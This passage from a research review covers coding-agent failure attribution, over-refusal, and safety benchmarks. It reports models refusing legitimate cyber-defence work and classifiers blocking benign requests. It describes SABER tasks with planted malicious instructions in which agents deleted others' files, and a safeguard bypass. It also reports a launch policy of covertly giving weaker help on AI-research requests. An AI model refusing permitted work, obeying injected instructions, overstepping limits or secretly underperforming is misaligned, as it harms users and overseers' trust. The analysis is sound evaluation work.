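| Unaddressed requirement | 41 | 8 | 2 | 51 |
| Inadequate defence | 31 | 6 | 0 | 37 |
| Defect in the code change | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All cases | 73 | 19 | 3 | 95 |

In most cases the agent left an existing flaw in place, so there was no bad edit to find. The agent added the flaw in 19 cases, and in 14 of them the origin came before the write that introduced it. In the other five, the whole run was a single message, so the origin was an earlier turn in every case that had one. These results are weaker evidence for early mistakes than they seem, because the rule allows only the write itself or an earlier turn as the origin.

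SAGE also flags missed opportunities to notice the error. These are later turns in which the agent wrote or reviewed code with little or no specific reasoning about how to test the defence or which code the defence had to cover. It found at least one in 59 of the 95 cases. However, 22 of the 95 came from Aider, a harness whose traces here had only one message, so there was no later turn to flag. Excluding those, the figure is 59 of 73, or 81%.

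The AG2 harness includes an agent that reviews security, and SAGE flagged a turn by that reviewer in 28 of AG2's 32 silent failures. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often the reviewer fails. A reviewer that caught nine flaws out of ten would look just as bad. The same problem affects the origins, since secure repairs, which SAGE did not study, may also begin with a message that ignores security.

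### How reliable the labels are

Bai and colleagues had the same judge score 60 of the cases three times. In the 57 cases where SAGE found an origin every time, it gave the same type of origin in 96% and the same turn in 88%. When a second judge, Claude Opus 5, scored the 60 cases, SAGE found an origin from both judges' scores in 50 of them. The type matched in 92% of those 50 and the turn in 78%, so the two judges' scores led to the same turn in 39 of all 60 cases, or 65%. Some of this agreement is automatic, since a single-message trace has only one turn to choose.

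Human annotators checked a different part of the method by deciding whether the agent had inherited the flaw and, if not, which edit had introduced it. SAGE agreed with the first annotator on whether the flaw was inherited in 84% of the 95 cases, and on which edit introduced it in 81%. On a shared subset of 60 cases, the two annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time on the first question and 75% on the second.

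No human judged the origin turn, so the accuracy of SAGE's choice is unknown, and consistency is only weak evidence of it. For runs by GPT-5.5, SAGE always chose the same turn in the ten cases where it located one on all three tries, but it agreed with the first annotator about the code history in only 10 of 16 cases.

Some kinds of mistake are also much easier to detect than others. He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcBench*, defined 11 defects in how coding agents work and had two people review each of 200 cases. For needlessly repeated steps, 86% of the automatic detector's flags were correct, and it found 85% of the cases. For three defects that depend on the design of the workflow or its tools, only 55–64% of the flags were correct, and the detectors found 52–59% of the cases. A plan's neglect of a security requirement seems closer to these harder-to-detect defects. *ProcBench* also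 reports rates of 10.8–20.2% for "fragile success", in which a run succeeds through a poor process, so a defect in the process cannot simply be counted as a failed gate.

### Wrong file, wrong function or wrong edit

For ordinary bugs, the human fix shows roughly which code an agent needed to change. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, used these fixes to study 2,500 runs, with five combinations of harness and model each attempting the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some failed runs worked in the wrong files. Others reached the right file but missed the relevant function, or found the function and edited it wrongly. The study does not count the failures in each group, but it reports how far the agents got. The percentages below are shares of the 500 tasks.

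| Harness and model | Opened a file from the human fix | Edited one | Edited all of them | Resolved the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 99.8% | 95.0% | 85.0% | 77.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 95.8% | 86.2% | 78.4% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 99.4% | 93.6% | 83.6% | 71.6% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 64.2% |
| OpenCode, Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 94.2% | 84.6% | 71.4% |

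Nearly every run opened a relevant file. Codex and OpenCode, both with GPT-5.4, were 4 points apart on editing all the files and 14 points apart on resolving the task. Most of the 14-point gap probably comes from what the agents wrote in the files. An earlier study, *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025), found a similar pattern on SWE-bench Lite, where up to 81% of an agent's failed patches edited the right file.

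These columns are not strict requirements for success, because a correct repair can use different files from the human one. The study's "first passing validation command" milestone would have been a very poor requirement, since fewer than 5% of runs reached it, although 64–78% resolved the task.

Shu and colleagues also compared failed runs with successful runs on the same task. With GPT-5.4, failed OpenCode runs differed from successful Codex runs in their choice of files 95% of the time. This does little to explain the failures, because the figure was 93% in the wider comparison of the same two set-ups, which was not limited to failed runs. File choice was more informative with Opus 4.6, diverging in 38.5% of the comparisons with failed OpenCode runs, against 18.6% in the wider comparison.

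*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on larger jobs. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must build a feature from a written proposal, in software that averages 2.4 million lines of code. The best of 28 agents completed 14 tasks. To explain the failures, Peng and colleagues used fixed rules and a language-model judge to detect 24 kinds of mistake, such as misreading a requirement or never running a test. They counted each failed task as one unit and divided it among the mistakes detected in it, in proportion to a weight of 1 for high-confidence detections and 0.6 for medium-confidence ones. A task with one of each would contribute 0.625 units to the first mistake and 0.375 to the second.

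Locating code accounted for the most blame, an average of 30.9 units per agent, or about a third of the total. Editing came next with 25.3. Locating was the largest category for 19 agents and editing for the other nine. These units measure how often mistakes appeared in failed runs, whether or not they were the first mistake in the run.

The rules also affect which of the two categories a failure falls into. Almost all of the runs classed as failures to locate code edited some of the files in the human solution but missed others. Agents opened more of these files than they edited, so some "locating" failures may involve files that the agent had found but chose not to change.

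### From a label to a cause

Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, gave repair agents lists of suspicious locations from six existing tools, which should help agents that fail because they cannot find the right code. Across 18 combinations of tool, model and benchmark, the success rate changed by between −4.45 and +0.40 percentage points, and it fell in 17 of them. None of the changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The agents found relevant code slightly sooner with the lists, but even without them they had opened a file from the human fix in 88.6–99.4% of runs.

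A funnel can overstate how much correct locations help an agent repair bugs, as one result from this experiment shows. On a benchmark of Java bugs, GPT-5.6 Luna received lists of suspected bug locations from a tool called AutoFL. The agent repaired 79.2% of the bugs for which AutoFL ranked a correct location first, and 62.5% of those for which it found no correct location. Without any list, the agent repaired 79.2% and 63.0% of the same two groups, so the lists made almost no difference. The gap of almost 17 points arose because bugs that were easier to locate were also easier to repair.

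Knowing where to edit matters more for systems that cannot keep searching while they work. In *Beyond Localization*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the exact lines changed by the human fix to three systems that gather the relevant code before they write a patch. Each system then solved more of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, so poor locations had caused some of the earlier failures. All three still failed on more than half of the tasks.

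In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents must find and fix bugs without a report. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 2.9% of the bugs without help, 19.2% when given the exact lines, and 75.3% when given the original issue reports. *SWE-sweep* concludes that identifying and locating bugs is the hardest part. The gap between the last two results suggests that knowing what was wrong helped the agent much more than knowing where to look.

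Peng and colleagues also gave three agents a list of the files in the solution and a description of its programming interfaces. The agents' success rates rose from 14% to 34%, from 3% to 25% and from 1% to 17%. The experiment shows that the missing information mattered, but not how much of the gain came from the file list, since the interface descriptions also explained what to build.

Any such experiment needs a comparison run without the change, because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next try anyway. In one of Shi and colleagues' settings, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite repaired 41 bugs only with the list and 44 only without it. A developer who reran only the failures with the list would have counted 41 new repairs and missed the 44 bugs that the agent repaired only without it.

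Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that claims about causes should be based on this kind of controlled rerun. In the encryption example, a researcher would restore the run to the point just after the plan, replace ECB with a secure mode and let the agent continue. The researcher would repeat this many times and do the same with the original plan. If the changed plan led to secure patches more often, the choice of ECB was a cause of the failure. Bai and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they state that an origin turn is not a proven cause. The same caution applies to the failure labels in security-agent studies and to StructureClaw's counts of the first failed stage in structural design.

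Restoring a run exactly is hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the random number sequence. Once it was included, every copy matched the original. The final result had been the same in every case, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem.

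A causal test can also identify several responsible steps in the same run. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several corrected versions turns the failure into a success. A better plan at the start and a better review at the end might both qualify. Improving the review could be more useful, because it can catch mistakes from any earlier step. Under this rule, trying more corrected versions also makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead repeats a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, though its validation used only synthetic cases.

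### Why engineering teams rarely have the data

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Messy Middle* that engineering teams, unlike benchmark researchers, usually don't know how many attempts they started or how each one ended. They compared two sources of records on coding agents' work. One is the gateway, a server that passes requests to the model and logs the time, the model and the amount of text. The other is the transcript that the agent saves on the developer's computer. By default, neither records which task a request belongs to or whether the work led to an accepted patch. None of the monitoring tools they examined records the stage of the work by default.

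Suppose a developer abandons two sessions on a bug and fixes it in a third. A manager could count one success in one task or one success in three attempts, but nothing in the logs links the three sessions. The project's history of accepted changes has no record of the two abandoned sessions, so a funnel built from it would contain only successes.

Hou and colleagues tested a logging tool in a small deployment for 93 days, covering 51 sessions and 6,775 requests. The gateway recorded only 91 of the requests because the other 98.7% used subscription logins, which bypassed it. That percentage reflects how one group paid for its agents and could be very different elsewhere. In a separate test of 60 requests, the transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the gateway had sent the requests to MiniMax-M2.7, so a team comparing models from transcripts alone would have credited the wrong one.

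Combining the two sources requires matching records by time, model and length, and Hou and colleagues have not measured how often their matching is wrong. Outcomes are also hard to determine, since a session whose patch will arrive tomorrow looks the same today as one the developer has abandoned. Collecting everything also carries risks, because transcripts can contain private code and passwords, and managers could misuse counts of retries to rank staff. Hou and colleagues recommend voluntary collection and a minimum group size for any published figure.

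Finding the first mistake requires an even more detailed record, including a copy of the code after each edit. SAGE and the first annotator agreed on which edit introduced the mistake in four of the seven silent failures where only the final file survived. They agreed in 57 of the 66 runs with a single edit.

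## What refusal rates miss: student cyber defenders and coding agents at work

Refusals are much easier to record than bad edits, because an evaluator can count them in a model's replies without running any code or knowing the right answer. Researchers therefore usually judge a safety intervention by two refusal rates. The model should refuse most harmful requests, such as those in the HarmBench benchmark, and few harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as those in the XSTest benchmark.

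The second rate measures over-refusal, so in an engineering task it covers only the first stage, when the model accepts or refuses the request. A model that never refuses can still write a patch that does not compile. It can also do damage while working on a reasonable request, and neither rate would measure that damage.

### Students defending a network

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the competition, each with a single reply from a language model. Because the organisers had approved the whole exercise, the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake. The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

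Refusals were more common when a request contained one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload". The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Wording of the request | Requests | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack-related word | 2,272 | 255 | 11.2% |
| Attack-related word | 118 | 36 | 30.5% |
| Attack-related word, no mention of authorization | 108 | 31 | 28.7% |
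| Attack-related word and mention of authorization | 10 | 5 | 50.0% |

Campbell and colleagues did not pair each request with a neutral version, though they call the neutral requests "semantically equivalent" to the others. Students who wrote "exploit" were probably asking for different help from students who didn't, so the difference in tasks may explain part of the gap. The 50.0% rate comes from only ten requests, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

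Across all requests, the models refused 21.8% of those that mentioned authorization and 11.6% of the rest. The criterion for mentioning authorization was loose. "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side) counted, but so did any request containing "our network" or "pentest" (penetration test, an authorized attack on a system to find its weaknesses).

The researchers also had a language model rewrite requests to remove the mentions of authorization, and the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence that the wording matters, but it isn't conclusive. They describe rewriting the requests that the models had refused, and they don't report rerunning the originals. If a model refuses partly by chance, it would have answered some of the original requests on a second try anyway.

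The 11 words explain few of the refusals, since 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none of them. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. They scored each by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier that used only attack-related words and authorization scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refusals seem to depend on what a request is about, and defenders' work requires them to ask about attacks.

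The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, and 18.9% about incident response. They refused none about log analysis. The paper's text doesn't give the number of requests for each task, and the 43.8% could reflect as few as 7 refusals in 16 requests.

The refusal rates by task are harder to trust because of how refusals were detected. A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. The list includes "I can't help" but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful reply that describes a suspicious file as potentially malicious would count as a refusal, which could inflate the rate for malware analysis in particular.

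Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had flagged 50% as refusals, the researchers judged 35% to be refusals, and the two agreed on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 flagged replies were not refusals and 5 of the 100 unflagged replies were. The program flagged only 12% of all replies, so the sample must have contained a far larger share of flagged replies than a random one would. If the same error rates hold in the full set, the program wrongly flagged about 102 replies and missed about 105 refusals. The overall refusal rate would stay near 12%, so the check does not support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their refusal rates are upper bounds. About a third of the replies counted as refusals would be answers.

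All three models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. More fundamentally, nobody checked whether the other 88% of replies were right or whether the students could use them. If every refusal became an answer, and those answers worked as often as the rest, the number of successes would rise by about 14%. That could mean going from 80 working answers to 91, or from 8 to 9. The paper's methods include comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score. This would have come closer to measuring how refusals affected the defence, but the paper reports no result. Finding out whether wording also affects the quality of a repair requires the later gates.

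### Coding agents that go ahead

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, judged agents by what they had done to a project by the end of a run. Thirteen models each attempted 716 tasks, for a total of 9,308 runs. Each task placed the agent in an isolated software project where it could run commands and change files. The requests were reasonable, but every project contained a hazard:

- In 289 tasks, project files or tool outputs contained malicious instructions.
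- In 186 tasks there was no attacker, but the agent could choose between a safe method and a risky one.
- In 241 tasks, notes or settings in the project indicated that it would be unsafe to carry out the request directly.

In one task without an attacker, the user wanted to clear one project's old files from a shared disk. Claude Opus 4.6 moved only that project's files. DeepSeek-R1 chose a quicker tool that also deleted other projects' files.

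Hu and colleagues scored harm and completion together. They used fixed rules to detect harmful commands and changes, and a language-model judge to detect harm the rules had missed. The judge also classified whether the agent had completed the task, refused it or failed. A refusal earned credit only if the agent had no clear safe way to proceed. Otherwise, they counted it as "incapable", along with ordinary failures. The single-model rows below are derived from the published rates.

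| Share of all runs | Completed safely | Refused with good reason | Did harm | Failed or refused needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 20.7% | 2.2% | 64.6% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.0% | 7.7% | 46.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.3% | 3.4% | 52.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.2% | 2.2% | 53.5% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.2% | 0.1% | 78.9% | 6.8% |

Opus 4.6 had the best rate of safe completion, at 31.0%. Across all models, agents completed the task in 62.2% of runs but did harm in two thirds of those. A benchmark that checked only for completion would have scored these harmful runs as successes.

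Agents refused in less than 6% of runs. They refused with good reason in 206 runs, without good reason in 233, and only after doing harm in 103. Over-refusal affected 2.5% of runs, while harm affected 64.6%.

Excluding incapable runs, agents did harm in 68.3% of runs on tasks with no attacker, close to the 70.1% on tasks with malicious instructions. The rate was highest, at 82.5%, where the project contained warnings. Training a model to refuse malicious requests does little to prevent harm on the 186 tasks with no attacker, because the right response there was to do the job by the safer method.

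Opus 4.6 looked extremely cautious on the usual refusal tests, but it did harm in almost half of its SABER runs. It complied with 0.6% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, and Hu and colleagues report a score of only 32.2% on XSTest, where a higher score means less over-refusal. The exact XSTest figure is hard to interpret because they define the score in one place as compliance with safe requests and in another as the rate of correct responses.

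Excluding incapable runs, in which the model fails to make progress, also affects comparisons between models. Hu and colleagues exclude these runs from their main metric, which shows DeepSeek-V3 doing harm in 72.4% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 63.9%. Their harm rates across all runs are almost equal, because DeepSeek-V3 failed to make progress more often. A company estimating how much damage to expect from 100 assigned tasks needs the rate across all runs. The rate that excludes incapable runs is better for judging how carefully a model behaves once it gets to work, although it compares the models on different sets of runs.

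SABER builds a hazard into every task, so its harm rates do not describe everyday work. The models it tested are also no longer the newest. The scoring seems fairly reliable, since human auditors agreed with 350 of 360 labels that involved the judge. However, the audit did not cover harm flagged by the rules alone, and the judge could not overturn a rule. The labels for the causes of harm are less reliable. In the tasks with no attacker, the judge attributed 64 harmful runs to planted instructions, though those tasks contained none.

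The choice of harness affected whether agents completed any work more than it affected safety. On a sample of 100 tasks, switching to either of two alternative harnesses raised the share of incapable runs from 11.3% to 22.1% and 20.9%, but the share of safe outcomes stayed at about 26%.

SABER did not run the same model with and without a safety intervention, so it cannot show how much an intervention reduces the model's usefulness. In 206 of its runs, refusing was the right outcome, but a funnel whose first stage is "gave an answer" would count those runs as losses. That stage works only for requests the model ought to fulfil. A low refusal rate also does not mean that an agent can do the work, since security agents can fail without refusing.

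### Claude Fable 5 and the requests it passed on

A safety intervention can also change which model answers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for dangerous content. When they block a cybersecurity request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The user still gets a reply, so coverage may not fall. Any loss would appear at later stages, if Opus 4.8's patches build or pass tests less often than Fable 5's.

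Security professionals complained within a day. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026), a TechCrunch article, quoted the researcher Valentina Palmiotti as saying that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, who works at a security start-up, told TechCrunch that merely asking for secure code triggered the switch to the weaker model, according to AIChief. He also called the problem understandable at such an early stage. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 would not do his routine work in incident response and forensics.

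Anthropic's figure sounded much milder, with the switch to Opus 4.8 happening in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Both accounts can be true, because most sessions have nothing to do with security. Suppose 2% of sessions involve security work and the classifiers interrupt all of them. The overall rate would be 2%, yet defenders could not use the model for any of their work. A fair estimate of the effect on defenders would be the share of defenders' sessions that are interrupted.

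In a statement that June, Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad. About a week before the launch, it had said that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the model's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and made this "safety margin" much larger than in any earlier launch. The company argued that the wide margin allowed it to offer the model's other abilities to everyone.

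On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both versions of the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone for almost three weeks, until 1 July. Refusal rates don't measure this kind of loss, because a model that is switched off receives no requests.

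Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many. Anthropic also said that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, ordinary programmers had more harmless requests flagged in exchange for a small gain in security. The gain would be larger if the classifier also stops related techniques that nobody has reported yet.

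In early testing of Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the safeguards are as robust as before, as the company says, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms. The figures do not show how many of the remaining blocks are false alarms, or how much more work defenders now complete.

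A count of blocked requests would have missed another of Fable 5's safeguards at launch. The model was to identify requests about developing advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. An outsider could have detected this only by testing the quality of the answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology and its promise to make the limits visible.

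### Judging a request by its content

A developer that wants fewer false alarms needs a better rule for what to block. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose looking at the technical content of a request and ignoring what the user says about their motives. They give an example in which three leading models refused one request and carried out another for exactly the same actions, because the opening words were different. Under their framework, a developer rates each request on five scales:

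- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of an attack the answer would carry out.
- **Offensive risk:** how much harm the attack could do.
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the answer would supply.
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often defenders make such a request.

Linder and colleagues estimate the danger from a single answer, because a few skilled attackers cause most of the harm. They add up the benefit over all users, so refusing a modestly useful request can withhold a lot of help in total if thousands of defenders make it. Technical complexity raises both the danger and the benefit, since an answer that supplies rare expertise helps inexperienced attackers and defenders.

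The developer then decides how to combine the ratings. The strictest policy in the paper answers only when the risk is low and the defensive benefit is at least moderate. In one of the paper's examples, experts rated a request for ways to start a script automatically when someone logs in to Windows. They judged it low in risk and quite common among legitimate users, but negligible in defensive benefit, so the strict policy would refuse it. Policies that use all five scales can take into account how common such requests are.

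Campbell and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that models should work out the user's intent and take authorization into account. Linder and colleagues object to this general approach because an attacker can hide their intent, which makes it impossible to infer reliably from a request. They have the stronger case on written claims, since any attacker can type "I am authorized." It is less clear that a model should become more suspicious of people who say it, as the competition data suggest models do.

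The framework rates each request separately, so an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. Experts do not always agree on the ratings, and Linder and colleagues leave automating them to others. They also do not test whether any of their policies helps defenders get more done. The benefit rating assumes that the model fulfils the request. If the model's fixes work one time in ten, defenders gain far less than the rating implies, and attackers' gains likewise depend on how often the model succeeds. To weigh defenders' gains against attackers' properly, a developer would need success rates at the later gates for both kinds of work.

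### Checking who is asking

Anthropic's rules, published in July, also sort requests by content, into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk activities, such as penetration testing. They should allow many low-risk security tasks, though they still block a large fraction of these. They should not block benign work, including secure coding, incident response and fixing known vulnerabilities. By this standard, the blocks that Suiche and Lee described were false alarms.

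Content alone can't show whether a request in the high-risk category is legitimate, because a penetration tester and a criminal may need the same help. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. Linder and colleagues likewise suggest giving verified users more freedom. Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has offered three levels of access for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

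| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

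This replaces a claim in a prompt with evidence that somebody has checked, but it also adds steps before the first gate. A defender needs a paid plan, has to apply and prove their identity, and on most products must then wait for an administrator to switch on access. Anthropic warns that some permitted work may still be blocked after approval. A refusal rate measured among approved users would leave out everyone who gave up or failed at an earlier step, perhaps including the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. To include them, an evaluator would have to start counting from the defenders who need access.

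Some defenders can avoid the application by using a product that doesn't give them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner, Claude Security, in which Mythos 5 searches a customer's code and returns a list of vulnerabilities with suggested fixes. The customer cannot instruct the model to write an exploit, and a person must approve every patch. Because customers never prompt Mythos themselves, a count of refused prompts doesn't measure how well the scanner serves them. More useful measures would be how many of its findings are real and how many of its patches build, stop the exploit and pass review.

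## Vulnerability repair through five gates, with and without refusal training

To measure how much refusal training hinders defenders, an evaluator needs to compare two versions of one model that differ only in how readily they refuse, and follow both versions' patches to the last gate. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, July 2026) came fairly close to this. It compared two released models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with refusal-ablated derivatives, which are copies that third parties altered to refuse less. The paper calls the original models "aligned".

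### Five tasks and three wordings

Both versions of a model received the same prompts and settings, and the researchers scored them in the same way. A comparison between Gemma and an unrelated model would have mixed the effect of refusal training with differences in size and training data. The tasks run from a simple judgement to a working repair:

1. Detection: is this code vulnerable?
2. Classification: which type of weakness does it have, out of a standard catalogue called CWE?
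3. Finding the vulnerable lines.
4. Finding the root cause, meaning the lines that explain why the flaw exists, such as those where a check is missing.
5. Repair: writing a patch, which the researchers then apply, build and test.

Gemma did all five tasks and Qwen only the first three. For each answer $y$, the study defines utility as

$$U(y) = C(y) \times Q(y)$$

where $C(y)$ is 1 for a usable answer and 0 for any other, and $Q(y)$ is the score for quality. Averaged over all requests, utility equals coverage multiplied by the average quality of the usable answers. A model that gives 90 usable answers to 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 45 of them right has a coverage of 90%, a quality of 50% and a utility of 45%.

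The researchers also worded each request in three ways, keeping the code and the task the same. The neutral wording is a request for an ordinary code review. The authorized wording adds that this is an internal security review and that the user has permission to inspect the code. The third wording uses professional security terms, such as "exploitability" and "attacker-controlled input".

### Equal coverage, different answers

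On detection, the aligned Gemma gave usable answers to 3,510 of 3,600 requests (97.50% coverage), and the ablated one to 3,507 of 3,600 (97.42%). Counting refusals on this task would therefore suggest that ablation made no difference. Coverage was identical for both versions on classification (97.33%) and on finding vulnerable lines (97.00%).

The aligned and ablated versions of Gemma were also nearly equally accurate at detection. The aligned version was right on 58.4% of requests and the ablated one on 57.2%, while random guessing would score 50%. Wording mattered more on classification. The aligned version named the right weakness in 92 of 400 cases under neutral wording, but in only 69 under authorized wording and 70 with security terms. The ablated version named it in 72, 75 and 75 cases, respectively. Unusable answers can explain little of the aligned version's drop, because it gave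 only 32 of them on classification across all three wordings.

The aligned Qwen classified 48 of 400 cases correctly under neutral wording, and 58 and 56 under the other two wordings, so security language does not seem to make this model hold back.

The results for finding vulnerable lines are further evidence that a request's wording can hurt performance in models without refusal training. The table shows how many times, out of 700 requests for each wording, a model's first choice was a line that the dataset labels as vulnerable. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

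| | Neutral | Authorized | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, aligned | 74 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemma, ablated | 83 | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen, aligned | 46 | 24 | 16 |
| Qwen, ablated | 70 | 46 | 30 |

The ablated versions did better throughout, but they lost at least as many correct answers as the aligned ones under security wording. Whatever made the models worse at this task under that wording mostly remained after ablation. None of the four models would be much use to a defender, since even the best was wrong more than 85% of the time.

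The researchers tested only Gemma on root causes. The aligned version's first choice was right in 53 of 180 cases, and the ablated version's in 51.

A further experiment increased the density of security vocabulary in steps, with and without a statement of authorization. Without that statement, the aligned Gemma classified 28–33% of cases differently than it did under neutral wording, and the ablated version about 29%. The experiment had no control that reworded the request just as much without adding security terms, so some of these changes may reflect the ordinary sensitivity of language models to any change in a prompt.

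### The Java repair funnel

Li and colleagues used 59 vulnerabilities from Vul4J, a collection of 79 real flaws in Java projects. Each comes with a proof-of-vulnerability test and the project's own tests. Each version of Gemma tried every repair with three wordings of the request, for a total of 177 attempts. The first of the five gates accepts any answer containing something that looks like a patch, and the last requires the patch to pass the project's wider tests.

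| Wording | Version | Attempts | Usable | Applied | Compiled | Blocks the flaw | Fully valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Aligned | 177 | 53 | 44 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| All three | Ablated | 177 | 120 | 115 | 58 | 12 | 6 |
| Neutral | Aligned | 59 | 32 | 29 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Neutral | Ablated | 59 | 40 | 38 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Authorized or security terms | Aligned | 118 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
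| Authorized or security terms | Ablated | 118 | 80 | 77 | 39 | 10 | 5 |

The two versions had almost identical coverage on detection, but the ablated version gave more than twice as many usable answers on repair. Evaluators can therefore use coverage to see the effect of refusal training, provided they measure it on the task that defenders need done. A developer who checked for over-refusal with easy questions about code would have missed this gap.

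Most of the gap between the aligned and ablated versions comes from how the request was worded. The aligned version gave 32 usable answers out of 59 under neutral wording, 13 when the request mentioned authorization and 8 when it used security terms. Telling the model that the work was authorized made it less useful, as in the student competition. The ablated version's coverage stayed at 68% regardless of wording, and five of its six full repairs came from the two security wordings.

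Under neutral wording, the ablated version still led at the first three gates, but the aligned version completed two full repairs and the ablated version completed one. These counts are far too small to show that either version repairs better. The six repairs may involve as few as four distinct vulnerabilities, because each flaw appears three times in the total and the repairs cover four types of weakness.

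The first gate does not separate refusals from malformed answers, and both probably contributed to the failures. The ablated version failed it 57 times, and a model altered to refuse less is unlikely to have refused that often. Even under neutral wording, the aligned version failed it in 27 of 59 Java tasks, compared with 3 of 71 in Python and 3 of 65 in C and C++. Something about the Java tasks, perhaps the answer format, seems to have caused failures in both versions. When only the wording changed, the number of Java tasks in which the aligned version passed the gate fell further, from 32 to 8. This is better evidence of a safety effect, because the ablated version's number did not fall.

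The researchers also read individual cases to see why patches failed later. Some patches blocked the test input without removing the flaw, and some enforced the wrong security rule. Others did not fit into the surrounding project, and some looked like patches but changed nothing that mattered.

### Neutral wording in Python, C and C++

Li and colleagues repeated the neutral version of the repair task in other languages. The Python tasks come from PatchEval, a 2025 benchmark. The C and C++ tasks come from Vul4C, which is from the same survey by Hu, Li and colleagues as the five rates for judging repair tools. A dash marks a gate with no count in the study.

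| Language | Version | Attempts | Usable | Applied | Compiled | Blocks the flaw | Final gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Aligned | 71 | 68 | 61 | – | 6 | 6 |
| Python | Ablated | 71 | 61 | 58 | – | 6 | 5 |
| C and C++ | Aligned | 65 | 62 | 58 | 36 | – | 7 |
| C and C++ | Ablated | 65 | 54 | 50 | 29 | – | 4 |

The aligned version led at the final gate in both benchmarks, though again by only a few repairs, and the final gate differs somewhat between them. More surprisingly, the aligned version also gave more usable answers. If refusals were the main reason for unusable answers, the ablated version should have given more usable ones. The same thing happened with Qwen on detection, where the ablated version gave about 176 fewer usable answers out of 3,600. Most likely, altering the models also made them a little worse at producing answers in the required form.

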